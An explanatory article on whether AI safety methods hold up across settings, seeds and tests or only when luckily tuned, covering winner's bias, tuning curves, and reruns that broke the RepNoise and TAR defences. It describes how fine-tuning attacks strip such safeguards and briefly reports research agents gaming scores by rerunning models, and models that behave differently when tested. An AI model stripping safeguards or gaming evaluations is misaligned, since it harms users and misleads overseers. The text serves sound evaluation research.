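# Judging whether a safety method works across many configurations or only when luckily tuned

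## What does it mean for a safety method to work only by lucky tuning?

A safety method is any change to an AI model, its training or its use that aims to reduce a harmful behaviour, such as filtering a chatbot's answers or training it to refuse requests for help with weapons. Almost every safety method has settings that someone must choose before using it. Researchers usually try several choices and publish the result of a good one. A method works only by lucky tuning when its published result depends so heavily on that choice, or on chance, that others who use it should not expect the same protection.

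### One method and its settings

Companies that sell access to a language model often let customers fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on the customer's own data. This carries a risk. Training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as computer code with hidden security holes, can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, to the point of suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five defences that a company could apply during the customer's training. One of them adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to make small:

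L(θ) = L_CE(θ) + λ · D_KL(θ, θ₀)

Here θ stands for the model in training and θ₀ for the original model, which the researchers presume to be safe. The first term, the cross-entropy loss, is small when the model predicts the customer's examples well. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of the original on the same text. The number λ is the penalty strength. Setting λ to 0 gives no protection, while with a very large λ the model hardly changes, so the customer pays for training that teaches it little. Kaczér and colleagues saw a similar trade-off: the penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but models learned poorly on an invented arithmetic task that called for unfamiliar behaviour.

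Whoever runs the training must also pick a learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. The penalty strength, the learning rate, the number of training steps and the prompt template (the fixed text that surrounds each user's message) are all *settings*. A *configuration* is one complete choice of all the settings. For example, five penalty strengths combined with two learning rates make ten configurations if everything else is held constant. The *family* is the set of configurations over which somebody claims that the method works, and it could consist of those ten. The *score* is the measured safety result in one configuration, such as the share of test questions that get a harmless answer, and a higher score means safer. A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training examples. Changing only the seed gives another run of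 the same configuration.

Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a tuning guide for engineers, sorts settings by their role in an experiment. If the question is whether the penalty helps, its presence or absence is the "scientific" setting. The penalty strength and learning rate are "nuisance" settings, which the experimenter has to retune on each side for the comparison to be fair. Settings held constant are "fixed", and the conclusion may not hold at other values of them. The guide also tells engineers not to adopt a change because of "a lucky configuration", a phrase that can describe two different situations.

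### A high score by chance

Safety scores are noisy. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) consider a test with 150 harmful prompts, half of which draw out a harmful answer. The standard deviation of that success rate is about 4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 42% to 58%. This includes only the variation due to which prompts were in the test. Randomness in training and in generating answers adds more, so 5 points is a reasonable figure for the total standard deviation.

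Suppose a developer tries 20 configurations that each have a true score of 70, measures each one once with noise of 5 points (one standard deviation), and keeps the highest score. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) gives the expected maximum of 20 independent, normally distributed errors as about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which is a little over 9 points here. On average, the developer would therefore report about 79 for a method whose true score is 70, without having done anything dishonest at any step. Errors with other distributions can inflate the score more. The paper proves an upper bound on the expected inflation from independent noise, which is about 15 points in this example.

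The excess shrinks when the configurations truly differ, because the winner then owes more of its lead to merit. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this. If the true scores have standard deviation s and the independent errors have standard deviation e, both normal, the best-looking candidate is overrated on average by

κ · e² / √(s² + e²)

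where κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws (1.77 for 16 candidates, 1.87 for 20). With s = 0 and e = 5 this gives the 9 points above. With s = 5 as well, it gives about 6.6. More test items help a good deal too. In experiments where language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept whatever scored better, Hu and Tang found that the final score exceeded accuracy on unseen items by 13 to 20 points when selection used 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. The tasks were question sorting and school arithmetic, not safety, but the statistics do not depend on the subject.

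The exaggeration also depends on whether all the candidates take the same test. An unusually easy set of prompts raises every configuration's score, and this shared error doesn't help any one of them win. Viakhirev and colleagues found that, for the same total number of items, the exaggeration was a median 4.9 times smaller when all candidates shared the items than when each had its own smaller set. The 9-point figure therefore applies to the noise that differs between configurations.

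In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent and test training methods against failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They compared the agents' best result with ideas from human researchers, but cautioned that the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods and so "biased upwards". They also flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had rerun the same model, hoping noise would raise the score.

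A rerun exposes this kind of luck only if it redraws whatever produced it. A rerun with a new seed but the same test prompts keeps any advantage that came from the prompts. With a new seed and new prompts, the developer's 79 should fall back to around 70.

### A real score in a narrow range

In the other kind of lucky tuning, the method really does work in the configuration tested, and it keeps scoring high however many times the test is rerun with new seeds and prompts. But it stops working when somebody changes a setting slightly.

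A method normally works best at a particular value of a setting. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that intervenes on a model's internal activations. The success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) dropped sharply as the strength of the intervention rose to 15. Above 15, protection got slightly worse and the model refused more harmless requests. A gradual decline like this does little harm. A method is less reliable when protection falls steeply near the published value, because a user whose setting is slightly off then gets little of the published protection.

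Repeating an experiment with several seeds does not detect lucky tuning. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) reports averages over three seeds, with one fixed set of training settings for every method in the comparison. The repeated seeds guard against random flukes, and the common settings help to isolate the idea under test, but neither shows how a method performs in neighbouring configurations. Those have to be tested directly. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) did this on a small scale. It moved two settings away from their best pair, from 15.0 and 1.0 to 12.0 and 2.5 in one case, and the reward stayed above the best competing method's (2.04 against 1.87). A random search can test more configurations. For *DriftNet* (2026), a detector of malicious instructions hidden in the material that an AI agent reads, 20 random configurations all scored between 0.983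 and 0.993 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. This narrow range leaves little room for a lucky choice among the settings that the search varied, at least on the synthetic test used.

In *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, Bell and Kampman (2021) distinguish two kinds of reproducibility. *Methodological* reproducibility means getting the same result again by methods as close as possible to the original, such as running the original code. *Inferential* reproducibility means reaching the same conclusion by independent means. A method that works only in a narrow range of settings will pass the first test but will probably fail the second, because an independent team will rarely make all the same choices.

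The team may also make a different choice without knowing it. Beyer and colleagues ran one well-known attack against one model under several implementations that a careful researcher might use, varying details such as the prompt template and the numerical precision of the weights. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%.

### Two methods, ten configurations

Suppose developers can run methods A and B in ten configurations each. Method A scores 0.95 in one configuration and 0.40 in the other nine, while method B scores 0.75 in all ten. Suppose also that many reruns have confirmed every score, so the scores aren't due to chance and only the second kind of luck remains.

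| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Average score, equal weights | 0.455 | 0.75 |
| Worst-case score | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Method A's average is (0.95 + 9 × 0.40) / 10 = 0.455. In general, a method has a score S(c) in each configuration c, and each configuration has a weight p(c), with the weights adding up to 1. The best score is the maximum of S(c) over the family, the worst-case score is the minimum, and the average score is the sum of p(c) · S(c). A paper that reports only best scores would rank A first by a wide margin, even though B is well ahead on worst-case and average scores.

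Real methods can show a milder form of this pattern. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of training a model on human preferences about safety and helpfulness. The methods performed similarly at their best settings but very differently as the settings moved away from those.

### Who fixes the configuration

Whether A or B is the better method depends on who, or what, will choose the configuration when the method is in use.

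Sometimes a developer chooses the configuration. For example, a company that applies the penalty method to its customers' training chooses λ itself. If it can try all ten configurations, measure each one properly and keep the best one in place, it should prefer A, because the nine bad configurations only add to the effort of the search. The best score is then the right measure, but it stops being right if the company can run only two or three trials, or if something later moves the system out of the chosen configuration.

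Circumstances that nobody controls can change the configuration in which a safety method has to work. A customer who fine-tunes a model to answer tax questions chooses data and a learning rate to suit that task. Kaczér and colleagues point out that a customer can push a model into harmful behaviour "intentionally or not". *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark of how well safety training survives later harmless fine-tuning, includes a check that varies the fine-tuning learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. Higher rates left less of the safety training intact, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same. When configurations vary in this way, the natural measure is an average score that gives more weight to the configurations customers are more likely to use, though the choice of weights needs its own justification.

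An opponent who wants harmful output from the model will look for the configuration where the protection is weakest and use it, even if an ordinary customer would hardly ever pick it. Against an opponent who can reach all ten configurations, the relevant score is 0.40 for method A and 0.75 for method B.

Different people may control different settings in the same system. In the penalty method, the company sets the penalty weight λ, but the customer may set the learning rate and may be careless or hostile. Suppose one value of λ scores 0.95 at one learning rate and 0.40 at another, while a second value scores 0.75 at both. A company that tests only at the first learning rate will choose the first value. If it wants protection from a hostile customer, it should choose the λ with the highest worst-case score, which is the second value.

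### Why this matters more for safety

When the goal is ordinary performance, a bad configuration tends to be easy to notice. A translation system trained with a poor learning rate produces poor translations, users complain, and an engineer tunes it again. A high best score is therefore useful even to people who start with a bad configuration, because they can see that it is bad and change it.

When a safety failure is common and easy to measure, developers can tune against it much as they tune for accuracy. Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that public tests can already measure. For all ten, the agents' top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

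Other failures are rare. Jailbreak tests typically contain 100 to 500 prompts, according to Beyer and colleagues. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 uses, a test of 500 typical uses will show no failures about 95% of the time. A configuration a hundred times safer would almost always show none either, so a developer can't use the test to choose between the two. At a million uses a day, the less safe one would fail about 100 times. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, includes the open question of how to detect risks too rare to observe directly.

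A failure may also stay hidden during testing. AISI's research problems include models that learn to behave differently in deployment than in training. Such a model's score measures its behaviour under test, so tuning for a higher score could select the configuration where the problem is hardest to detect.

Some failures cannot be tested for before the system is in use. AISI expects that people will be unable to evaluate highly capable systems on some high-stakes tasks. Chen and colleagues add failures too new to have a benchmark, and failures that may appear only during days of autonomous work and would take many long runs to observe reliably. Even a method that has done well in tests may not be tried under real conditions until after release. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that earlier studies of training a model on documents about well-behaved AI had not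 examined whether the effect persists through the later training that frontier models go through, or how this training affects those models in realistic work as agents.

This weakens the case for method A in particular. A developer can reliably get its 0.95 only by identifying the one good configuration, which requires a score that measures the failure in question. Without such a score, the developer has to pick blind. If all ten configurations are equally likely to be picked, method A's expected result is 0.455, however often other people have reproduced the 0.95.

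## How much do safety results change when the settings change?

Methods A and B are imaginary, but several research teams have repeated real safety experiments with a different seed, a different setting or a different way of measuring. They found that some published results depended on chance and some held only in a narrow range of settings. Others came from flawed tests that gave models good safety scores for reasons that had little to do with safety.

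### RepNoise and its random seeds

When a developer releases a model's weights for download, anyone can fine-tune the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing harmful requests. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, proposed a defence that the developer applies before release. The defence, RepNoise, changes the model so that its internal activations on harmful text look like random noise, which should leave an attacker's training with little to build on. The training minimises

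L = L_harmless + α · L_noise − β · L_harmful

The first term is the model's error in predicting harmless text, and keeping it low keeps the model useful. The second measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise. The third is the error in predicting harmful text, which training raises because of the minus sign. The weights α and β are settings.

In their main comparison, Rosati and colleagues attacked a small Llama 2 chat model with six versions of harmful fine-tuning. A classifier then rated the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1. The attacked model scored between 0.47 and 0.74 without a defence and between 0.08 and 0.13 with the RepNoise defence, close to the 0.05 of an unattacked model.

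All of the main results used the seed 42. An appendix gives results for three of the attacks with two more seeds:

| Attack | No defence | Seed 42 | Seed 7 | Seed 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate, 1,000 examples | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Higher learning rate, 1,000 examples | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| Higher learning rate, 10,000 examples | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Against the attack in the last row, RepNoise worked with one seed and failed completely with the other two. The mean over the three seeds is 0.54, whereas a reader of the main results would expect something near 0.12. Rosati and colleagues write that they left averages over seeds out of the main paper because of this sensitivity, and they acknowledge it as a limitation. (Their appendices disagree about seed 17. The table has it failing twice, while a passage on stronger attacks describes it as resisting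 well. Seed 7 fails in both accounts.)

Seed 42 is a common default, but if the team also used it while tuning the other settings, the search would have favoured values that happened to suit that seed.

RepNoise was also sensitive to its other settings. Against the same strong attack, doubling the learning rate of the defence training raised the harmfulness score from 0.12 to 0.74. Training for two epochs (passes through the data) instead of one raised it to 0.78. The score was 0.38 with β ten times larger and 0.75 with β ten times smaller. These figures suggest that RepNoise works only in a narrow range of settings, but the appendix gives only one figure for each setting. Changing the seed alone can move the score from 0.11 to 0.75, so we can't tell from single runs how much of the change came from the setting.

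Rosati and colleagues suspect that the sensitivity comes from randomising so many values, since RepNoise adds noise to the activations for every word fragment in every layer. They suggest compressing the activations first. They also got RepNoise to work on five other models, after searching over five learning rates and six values of β for each. RepNoise is therefore more promising for a developer who can try 30 configurations and test each one properly than for one who wants to apply a published recipe once. Even low harmfulness scores need checking, because some of the lowest came from models that had started to produce gibberish, which the classifier counts as harmless.

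### The same attacks, run five times

Rosati and colleagues released a defended model, so other researchers could repeat the attack on the same model. Qi, Wei and colleagues did this in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), using the original code, data, settings and scoring. Their only change was to shuffle the attacker's training examples. The original code didn't shuffle them and generated answers without randomness, so repeating the original experiment would have given the same number every time.

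Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different seeds. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one. The original figures lay within the range of the five runs, and the team reproduced them by turning the shuffling off again. So the published figures were correct and would have passed Bell and Kampman's test of methodological reproducibility, but they came from a single ordering of the training data.

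This variation comes from chance, and an attacker can exploit it by trying again. An attack that succeeds in one run out of five has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

The same study retested a second defence, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). In each round of training, TAR simulates several fine-tuning attacks on the current model, then adjusts the weights so that the attacked versions would do badly at the dangerous task. One released model was supposed to have lost its knowledge of biology relevant to weapons. The test used multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of expert knowledge related to weapons. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, and a lower score is again safer.

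In the original results, two of three attacks failed completely and one raised accuracy to around 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, all three exceeded 60% in their best runs, close to the model's accuracy before TAR. The original figures were within the range of the reruns. Chance in the choice of questions can't explain a 35-point jump on a benchmark with thousands of questions, so the variation must come from the attacker's training.

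### Other training code, schedules and data

Qi and colleagues then replaced the original attack code with a widely used public training library, keeping the listed settings the same. Attacks on both defences became more successful, and their results varied less between seeds. The RepNoise model became as vulnerable as the undefended model. The two programs differed in details like which parts of the text counted towards the loss. A paper's list of settings may therefore leave out choices that determine the result.

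Changing the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the learning rate rises and falls during training, had a similar effect on TAR. The attack sometimes failed under one of the original schedules but succeeded consistently under a new one. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR protects a model partly by making the start of an attacker's training unstable, which happens only under some schedules. This suggests that TAR works in a narrow range of settings. The team designed the new schedule after studying how TAR works, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary user's settings would break the defence. It still matters because TAR's stated purpose is to resist deliberate attacks.

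In the original TAR evaluation, Tamirisa and colleagues tested the defence against 28 attacks and reported the mean result. Twenty of the attacks were variations of fine-tuning on a single dataset. Only two used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, and these largely defeated TAR. Qi and colleagues point out that an average hides such a failure. If accuracy rose from 25% to 65% under those two attacks and stayed at 25% under the other 26, the mean would rise by less than 3 points.

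Changing the attacker's data had the most surprising result. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on data with no harmful content brought back much of its harmful behaviour. Fine-tuning the TAR model on texts whose content it was supposed to keep largely restored its accuracy on the weapons-related questions. Those texts could hardly have taught the model the missing knowledge, so it had probably been in the weights all along, and the tests that seemed to show its removal were flawed.

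Rosati and colleagues had reported that RepNoise protects against harmless fine-tuning, but their figures are mixed. They trained models on a large set of general instructions and had GPT-4 rate the answers to harmful questions on a five-point scale, where 5 is the most harmful. The score rose from 1.02 to 1.68 for the undefended model and from 1.16 to 2.13 for the RepNoise model. They also reported that the defence clearly failed when the attack data changed. When the defence was trained on one collection of harmful questions, the harmfulness score was 0.06 after an attack using the same collection and 0.74 after an attack using another. Adding examples from the second collection to the defence training reduced the score to 0.01. RepNoise seems to need examples very similar to the attacker's, which a developer will rarely have.

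Tamirisa and colleagues also found, independently, that RepNoise lacked robustness to their attacks. Their claims for TAR became more modest between versions. Qi and colleagues quote the original paper as claiming resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, tested with 28 attacks, while the revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps, tested with 26. Tamirisa and colleagues explain that they chose many of the attacks early on and later added some that had broken intermediate versions of TAR. This makes the test harder, but the attacks also helped to shape the method, so the test is not fully held out.

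Qi and colleagues note that both defences may still make some attacks harder, and that a safeguard could be useful even if it only prevented ordinary users from removing protections by accident. They object to claims that cover more configurations than the developers tested.

### Unlearning that depended on the prompt template

TAR is partly an *unlearning* method, meaning it tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. Researchers normally test this by giving the model a bare multiple-choice question and checking which of the letters A to D has the highest probability. The first released version scored about 25% on this test, which is the score expected from random guessing.

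Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the chat format that the underlying model normally uses. The model then tended to reply in full sentences, so GPT-4o and, separately, human readers identified which option each reply gave. Accuracy was consistently above 45% with either method across three seeds. The model had kept much of the knowledge, but the usual test had failed to detect it.

TAR's developers traced the problem to its training data. TAR uses one collection of texts to preserve the model's ordinary abilities, and that collection mistakenly included many biology texts, so training preserved some of what it was supposed to remove. The developers took these texts out and released a second version. When Qi and colleagues tested it, the chat format no longer raised the score.

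However, the repaired model often replied with nonsense when asked 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?" The team measured this with perplexity, which is higher when another language model finds a text less predictable. Average perplexity was 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for the first TAR version and 16.4 for the second. Accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 74.4% in the original model to 4.8% in the second version. On one benchmark of harmful requests, compliance rose from 4.3% to 18.8%. A model that produces nonsense will score 25% under almost any template, so a stable low score is good evidence of unlearning only if the model can still answer ordinary questions.

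### Measuring safety after harmless fine-tuning

Safety scores also vary when nobody is attacking the model. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on two harmless collections of instructions and answers. They repeated each training run with five random seeds and saved the model after each of five epochs. These runs and a further experiment, described below, produced 150 saved models. They gave each model 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and recorded the share it fulfilled, so a lower score is safer.

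In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained for four epochs fulfilled as few as 73% or as many as 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. Some of this gap comes from randomness in generating the answers. With 440 requests, that randomness has a standard deviation of at most about 2 points, so the highest and lowest of five equally safe models would differ by less than 5 points on average. Training probably accounts for much of the rest, but chance may have inflated this gap, since it was the largest of many.

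A difference of 9 points is large enough to mislead a team that trains one model with a new defence and one without. Even if the defence did nothing, the team might see results improve or worsen by several points.

Fraser and colleagues also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. For the Llama models, average harmfulness was always higher at temperature 0.7 than at 0, where the model picks the most probable word. For the Mistral models, temperature made no clear difference. Even for Llama, the ranges over the five seeds overlapped so much that researchers who tested only one model could have reached the opposite conclusion.

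Earlier studies gave conflicting results on how the number of training epochs affects harmfulness. One found slightly less harmful behaviour after five epochs than after one, while another found that harmfulness generally grew with more training. Fraser and colleagues tried four combinations of model and dataset, and in all four, harmfulness rose or stayed level after the first epoch. Their result favours the second study, but only for these models and one set of training settings.

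Fraser and colleagues replicated an earlier finding that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's safety training. In every case, the fine-tuned model was substantially more harmful than the original. The size of the increase varied with the seed, temperature and number of epochs, but the effect was large enough that changing these settings never reversed it.

A further experiment showed a limit to this finding. The team had a Llama model answer the questions in both datasets, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Harmfulness increased far less, and with one dataset the model was safer after the first epoch. Most of the increase in harmfulness therefore seems to come from new content in the training data, and little from the fine-tuning process itself.

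### One configuration, two scores

Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined two earlier defences against harmful fine-tuning. Vaccine makes a model's internal activations more resistant to disturbance, and Booster makes its weights less responsive to harmful training. The team trained and tested the default configuration of the combination twice, without fixing a seed. They summarised each run in a "resilience" score, for which higher is better:

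max(0, 50 − H₂/2) + max(0, 25 − (H₂ − H₁)/2) + F/4

H₁ and H₂ are harm scores from 0 to 100, measured before and after the attack. F is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses after the attack.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score before the attack (H₁) | 24 | 32 |
| Harm score after the attack (H₂) | 20 | 20 |
| Refusals after the attack (F) | 20% | 40% |
| Resilience score | 72 | 81 |

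Booster alone scored 82 and Vaccine alone scored 69.5. The combination looks much worse than Booster in the first run but almost equal to it in the second.

In the formula, five of the 9 points come from the refusal rate, which rose from 20% to 40%. The test had only ten prompts, so this was a difference of two answers. With ten prompts, an observed refusal rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 76%. Akram and colleagues estimate that they would need about 40 prompts for each method to distinguish reliably between refusal rates of 50% and 20%, and several hundred to distinguish between 50% and 40%.

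The other 4 points arise because the second model had a higher harm score before the attack, so its score fell further, and a fall improves the result under the formula. The harm score is also a poor measure of harm, because it counts words from a list that includes "harm", "illegal" and "address", even when they occur inside longer words. A refusal that contains all three gets 30 points for harm, while dangerous instructions that avoid the listed words get none. The harm score can therefore go down when an attack replaces refusals with harmful answers.

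Chance and a flawed test both affect the results in this case, and more runs would only address chance. Akram and colleagues disclose both problems. They decline to rank the methods by resilience and describe the differences between their defences as an observed pattern that needs a larger study.

### Details of the attack and the prompts

Tests with hundreds of prompts can be unreliable too. Beyer and colleagues found that one jailbreak attack succeeded 71% to 85% of the time across versions with a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message), but 47% of the time without one. In another experiment, on a Llama 2 model, mishandling an invisible space character reduced the attack's success by 28%. The character disappears when software converts the model's output to ordinary text, so a researcher could easily overlook the mistake.

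Bugs in the implementation of an attack usually weaken it, which makes a defence look better than it is. A team that sees an attack fail against its new defence has little reason to look for a bug in the attack. Repeating the experiment with other seeds wouldn't reveal the bug, since every run would contain it. An independent implementation of the attack is a better check.

The choice of prompts also adds uncertainty. Beyer and colleagues found that some researchers used only 40, 50 or 100 prompts from larger collections, often without explaining how they picked them. Beyer and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2024 paper on safety training by Guan and colleagues, and found that some of its key results would have been statistically inconclusive if they had been based only on public test sets.

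Beyer and colleagues accept that academic teams often lack the computing power for larger tests. One common automated attack needs 256,000 model evaluations per prompt at its default settings. But after a small, poorly documented test, later teams have to rerun every older method on their own prompts to make a fair comparison.

### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

Some methods change a model's activations while it is running, without changing its weights. For example, researchers can build a steering vector from the difference between the model's activations on examples of a desired behaviour and on examples of the opposite. They add this vector to the activations whenever the model is in use. One setting is the type of prompt used to collect the examples.

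In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared steering vectors made with seven prompt types. All seven types moved the model towards the desired behaviour on average, and none was clearly better than the others, even though the resulting vectors often pointed in different directions.

The effect on individual inputs was much less reliable. Braun and colleagues found that steering often moved the model away from the desired behaviour. A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), reports that this happened on 3% to 50% of test inputs, depending on the dataset. For the six datasets where steering worked best, the vectors raised the log-odds of the desired answer by 2.12 to 3.15 on average, equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 8 to 23. For the six where it worked worst,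 steering moved the model the wrong way on around half of the inputs, and with some prompt types the average effect was negative.

Such a large difference between datasets is unlikely to be due to chance. Steering works only for a narrow range of target behaviours, and a developer may not think of the target behaviour as an adjustable setting. A developer who confirmed that a vector works with seven prompt types on one behaviour would still not know whether steering works on another.

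Braun and colleagues offer an explanation that a developer can check in advance. Each pair of training examples gives a difference in activations. When these differences point in similar directions, as measured by cosine similarity, the resulting steering vector tends to work well. If they vary widely in direction, the model probably doesn't represent the behaviour as a single direction, so adding one vector is unlikely to control it reliably.

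## How good is a method after a stated amount of tuning?

A developer who picks a configuration of method A at random gets 0.455 on average, while one who tests all ten and keeps the best gets 0.95. Most developers are somewhere in between, able to test a few configurations and keep the best. Several researchers have therefore proposed judging a method by the score a user can expect after trying k configurations, where k is the tuning budget. Each method then has a curve of expected scores instead of a single score, and which of two methods scores higher can depend on k.

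### The expected best of k trials

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, derived this curve for random search, in which the user draws every configuration independently from the same distribution. Let F(v) be the probability that one trial scores v or less. The best of k trials is v or less only if all k of them are, and since the draws are independent, the probability of that is F(v)^k. Write F(v⁻) for the probability of scoring strictly less than v. The best score then equals v with probability F(v)^k − F(v⁻)^k, and the expected best is

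E[best of k] = Σ v · (F(v)^k − F(v⁻)^k)

where the sum runs over all possible scores. Method A has only two. The best of k trials is 0.40 if every draw misses the good configuration, which has probability 0.9^k, and 0.95 otherwise. Its expected best is therefore

0.40 · 0.9^k + 0.95 · (1 − 0.9^k) = 0.40 + 0.55 · (1 − 0.9^k)

| Trials (k) | Method A, expected best | Method B | Chance that A's user still has 0.40 |
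|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.75 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 59% |
| 9 | 0.737 | 0.75 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.758 | 0.75 | 35% |
| 20 | 0.883 | 0.75 | 12% |

Method A passes method B at the tenth trial. (A user who never tries the same configuration twice would get there at the seventh. With a continuous setting like a learning rate, exact repeats practically never happen, so the distinction disappears.)

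After ten trials, about 65% of A's users have a score of 0.95 and the other 35% have 0.40, so nobody gets the expected value of 0.758. The median score rises from 0.40 to 0.95 at the seventh trial, which puts it above the mean. For a safety method, the 35% of users still at 0.40 may matter more than either the mean or the median.

The calculation assumes that the user can read the true score of each configuration. With noisy scores, the curve rises even when all the configurations are equally good, as it would for the developer who kept the highest-scoring of 20. Choosing the configuration on one test and plotting its score on a held-out test corrects for this. Tuning doesn't help if the test can't detect the failure at all.

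Dodge and colleagues found a real crossing much like the one between A and B. They ran 50 random trials of each of two programs that sort film reviews into five grades of approval. Logistic regression, which is simple and fast, had the higher expected accuracy with up to about 10 trials, and a neural network was better with more. A paper that reported only the best of 50 trials would have given accuracies of 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the neural network.

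Dodge and colleagues also reversed the calculation to estimate how much tuning another team would need to match a published score. For four models in one earlier paper, the estimates ranged from 2 to 20 trials. For a well-known question-answering model, the estimate was 55 trials, or 18 days on one graphics processor. Papers seldom report such figures. They checked 50 papers from a 2018 conference and found that 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched.

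### Estimating the curve

Nobody knows F exactly, but a team that has run N random trials can estimate F(v) as the share of those trials that scored v or less. This takes no extra training because tuning already produces the trials.

However, *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that this estimate is too low on average. Suppose three trials scored 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and we want the expected best of two. Using the observed shares in the formula is equivalent to drawing two of the scores with replacement. A third of the time this draws the same trial twice, which lowers the estimate to 0.76. Tang and colleagues use an unbiased estimator instead, which averages the higher score over all pairs of different trials. The higher scores in the three pairs are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, so the estimate is 0.80.

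The bias can change which method appears better. In a simulation based on real tuning data for two document classifiers, with 25 trials each, the original estimator on average favoured the wrong classifier for budgets of 20 to 25 trials. An unbiased estimator may still vary more from one sample to the next, so it isn't necessarily the better choice. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues), a follow-up by the original team, compares three estimators on bias, variance and mean squared error.

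Sampling error is usually the bigger problem. If a team runs 50 trials of method A without knowing its true distribution, and five of them score 0.95, it would estimate that 10% of configurations are good, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3% to 21.8%. Ten trials would find a good configuration 29% of the time at the low end of that interval and 91% at the high end. The expected best score from ten trials could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.90, so even after 50 trials the team can't tell whether A beats B at a budget of ten.

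The bootstrap is a common way to get error bars. It resamples the observed trials many times and measures how much the answer varies. It works badly for maxima, because no resample can contain a score higher than the best one already seen. Tang and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time once the budget reached 20.

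Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, solve this by first computing upper and lower bounds that contain all of F with a chosen probability. They then raise both bounds to the power k and take the median of each, which gives a band around the median tuning curve. If the scores follow any continuous distribution, the band contains the entire true curve with exactly the chosen probability, even for a small sample. The guarantee is weaker for the mean curve, because the band is wider than necessary and is informative only if the score has known limits, as a percentage does.

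Lourie and colleagues drew two samples of 25 trials from the same data on document classifiers. In the curves estimated from one sample, one classifier eventually overtook the other, while in the curves from the second sample it never did. Nothing in either set of curves indicated that the result was unreliable. In another comparison, 48 trials for each of two language models were enough to produce 80% confidence bands that did not overlap at any budget. The number of trials a safety study needs will likewise depend on how far apart the methods are.

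### A protocol for comparing training methods

An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training. Researchers have argued for years over whether the popular optimizer Adam is better than the older stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, pointed out that earlier comparisons looked at the best result of each and ignored the cost of finding it. They proposed this procedure:

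1. Give each optimizer a probability distribution over its settings, which then counts as part of the optimizer.
2. For each task, draw many more configurations from this distribution than any budget under study, train a model with each, and store the results in a library.
3. Draw k results at random from the library and keep the best one. This simulates a user with a budget of k.
4. Repeat the draw many times and average the best results.
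5. To compare across tasks, divide each average by that of the best optimizer for the same task and budget, then take the mean over tasks.

With the library, simulating another thousand users requires no new training. To calculate the mean, Teja S and colleagues replaced steps 3 and 4 with the formula for the expected best.

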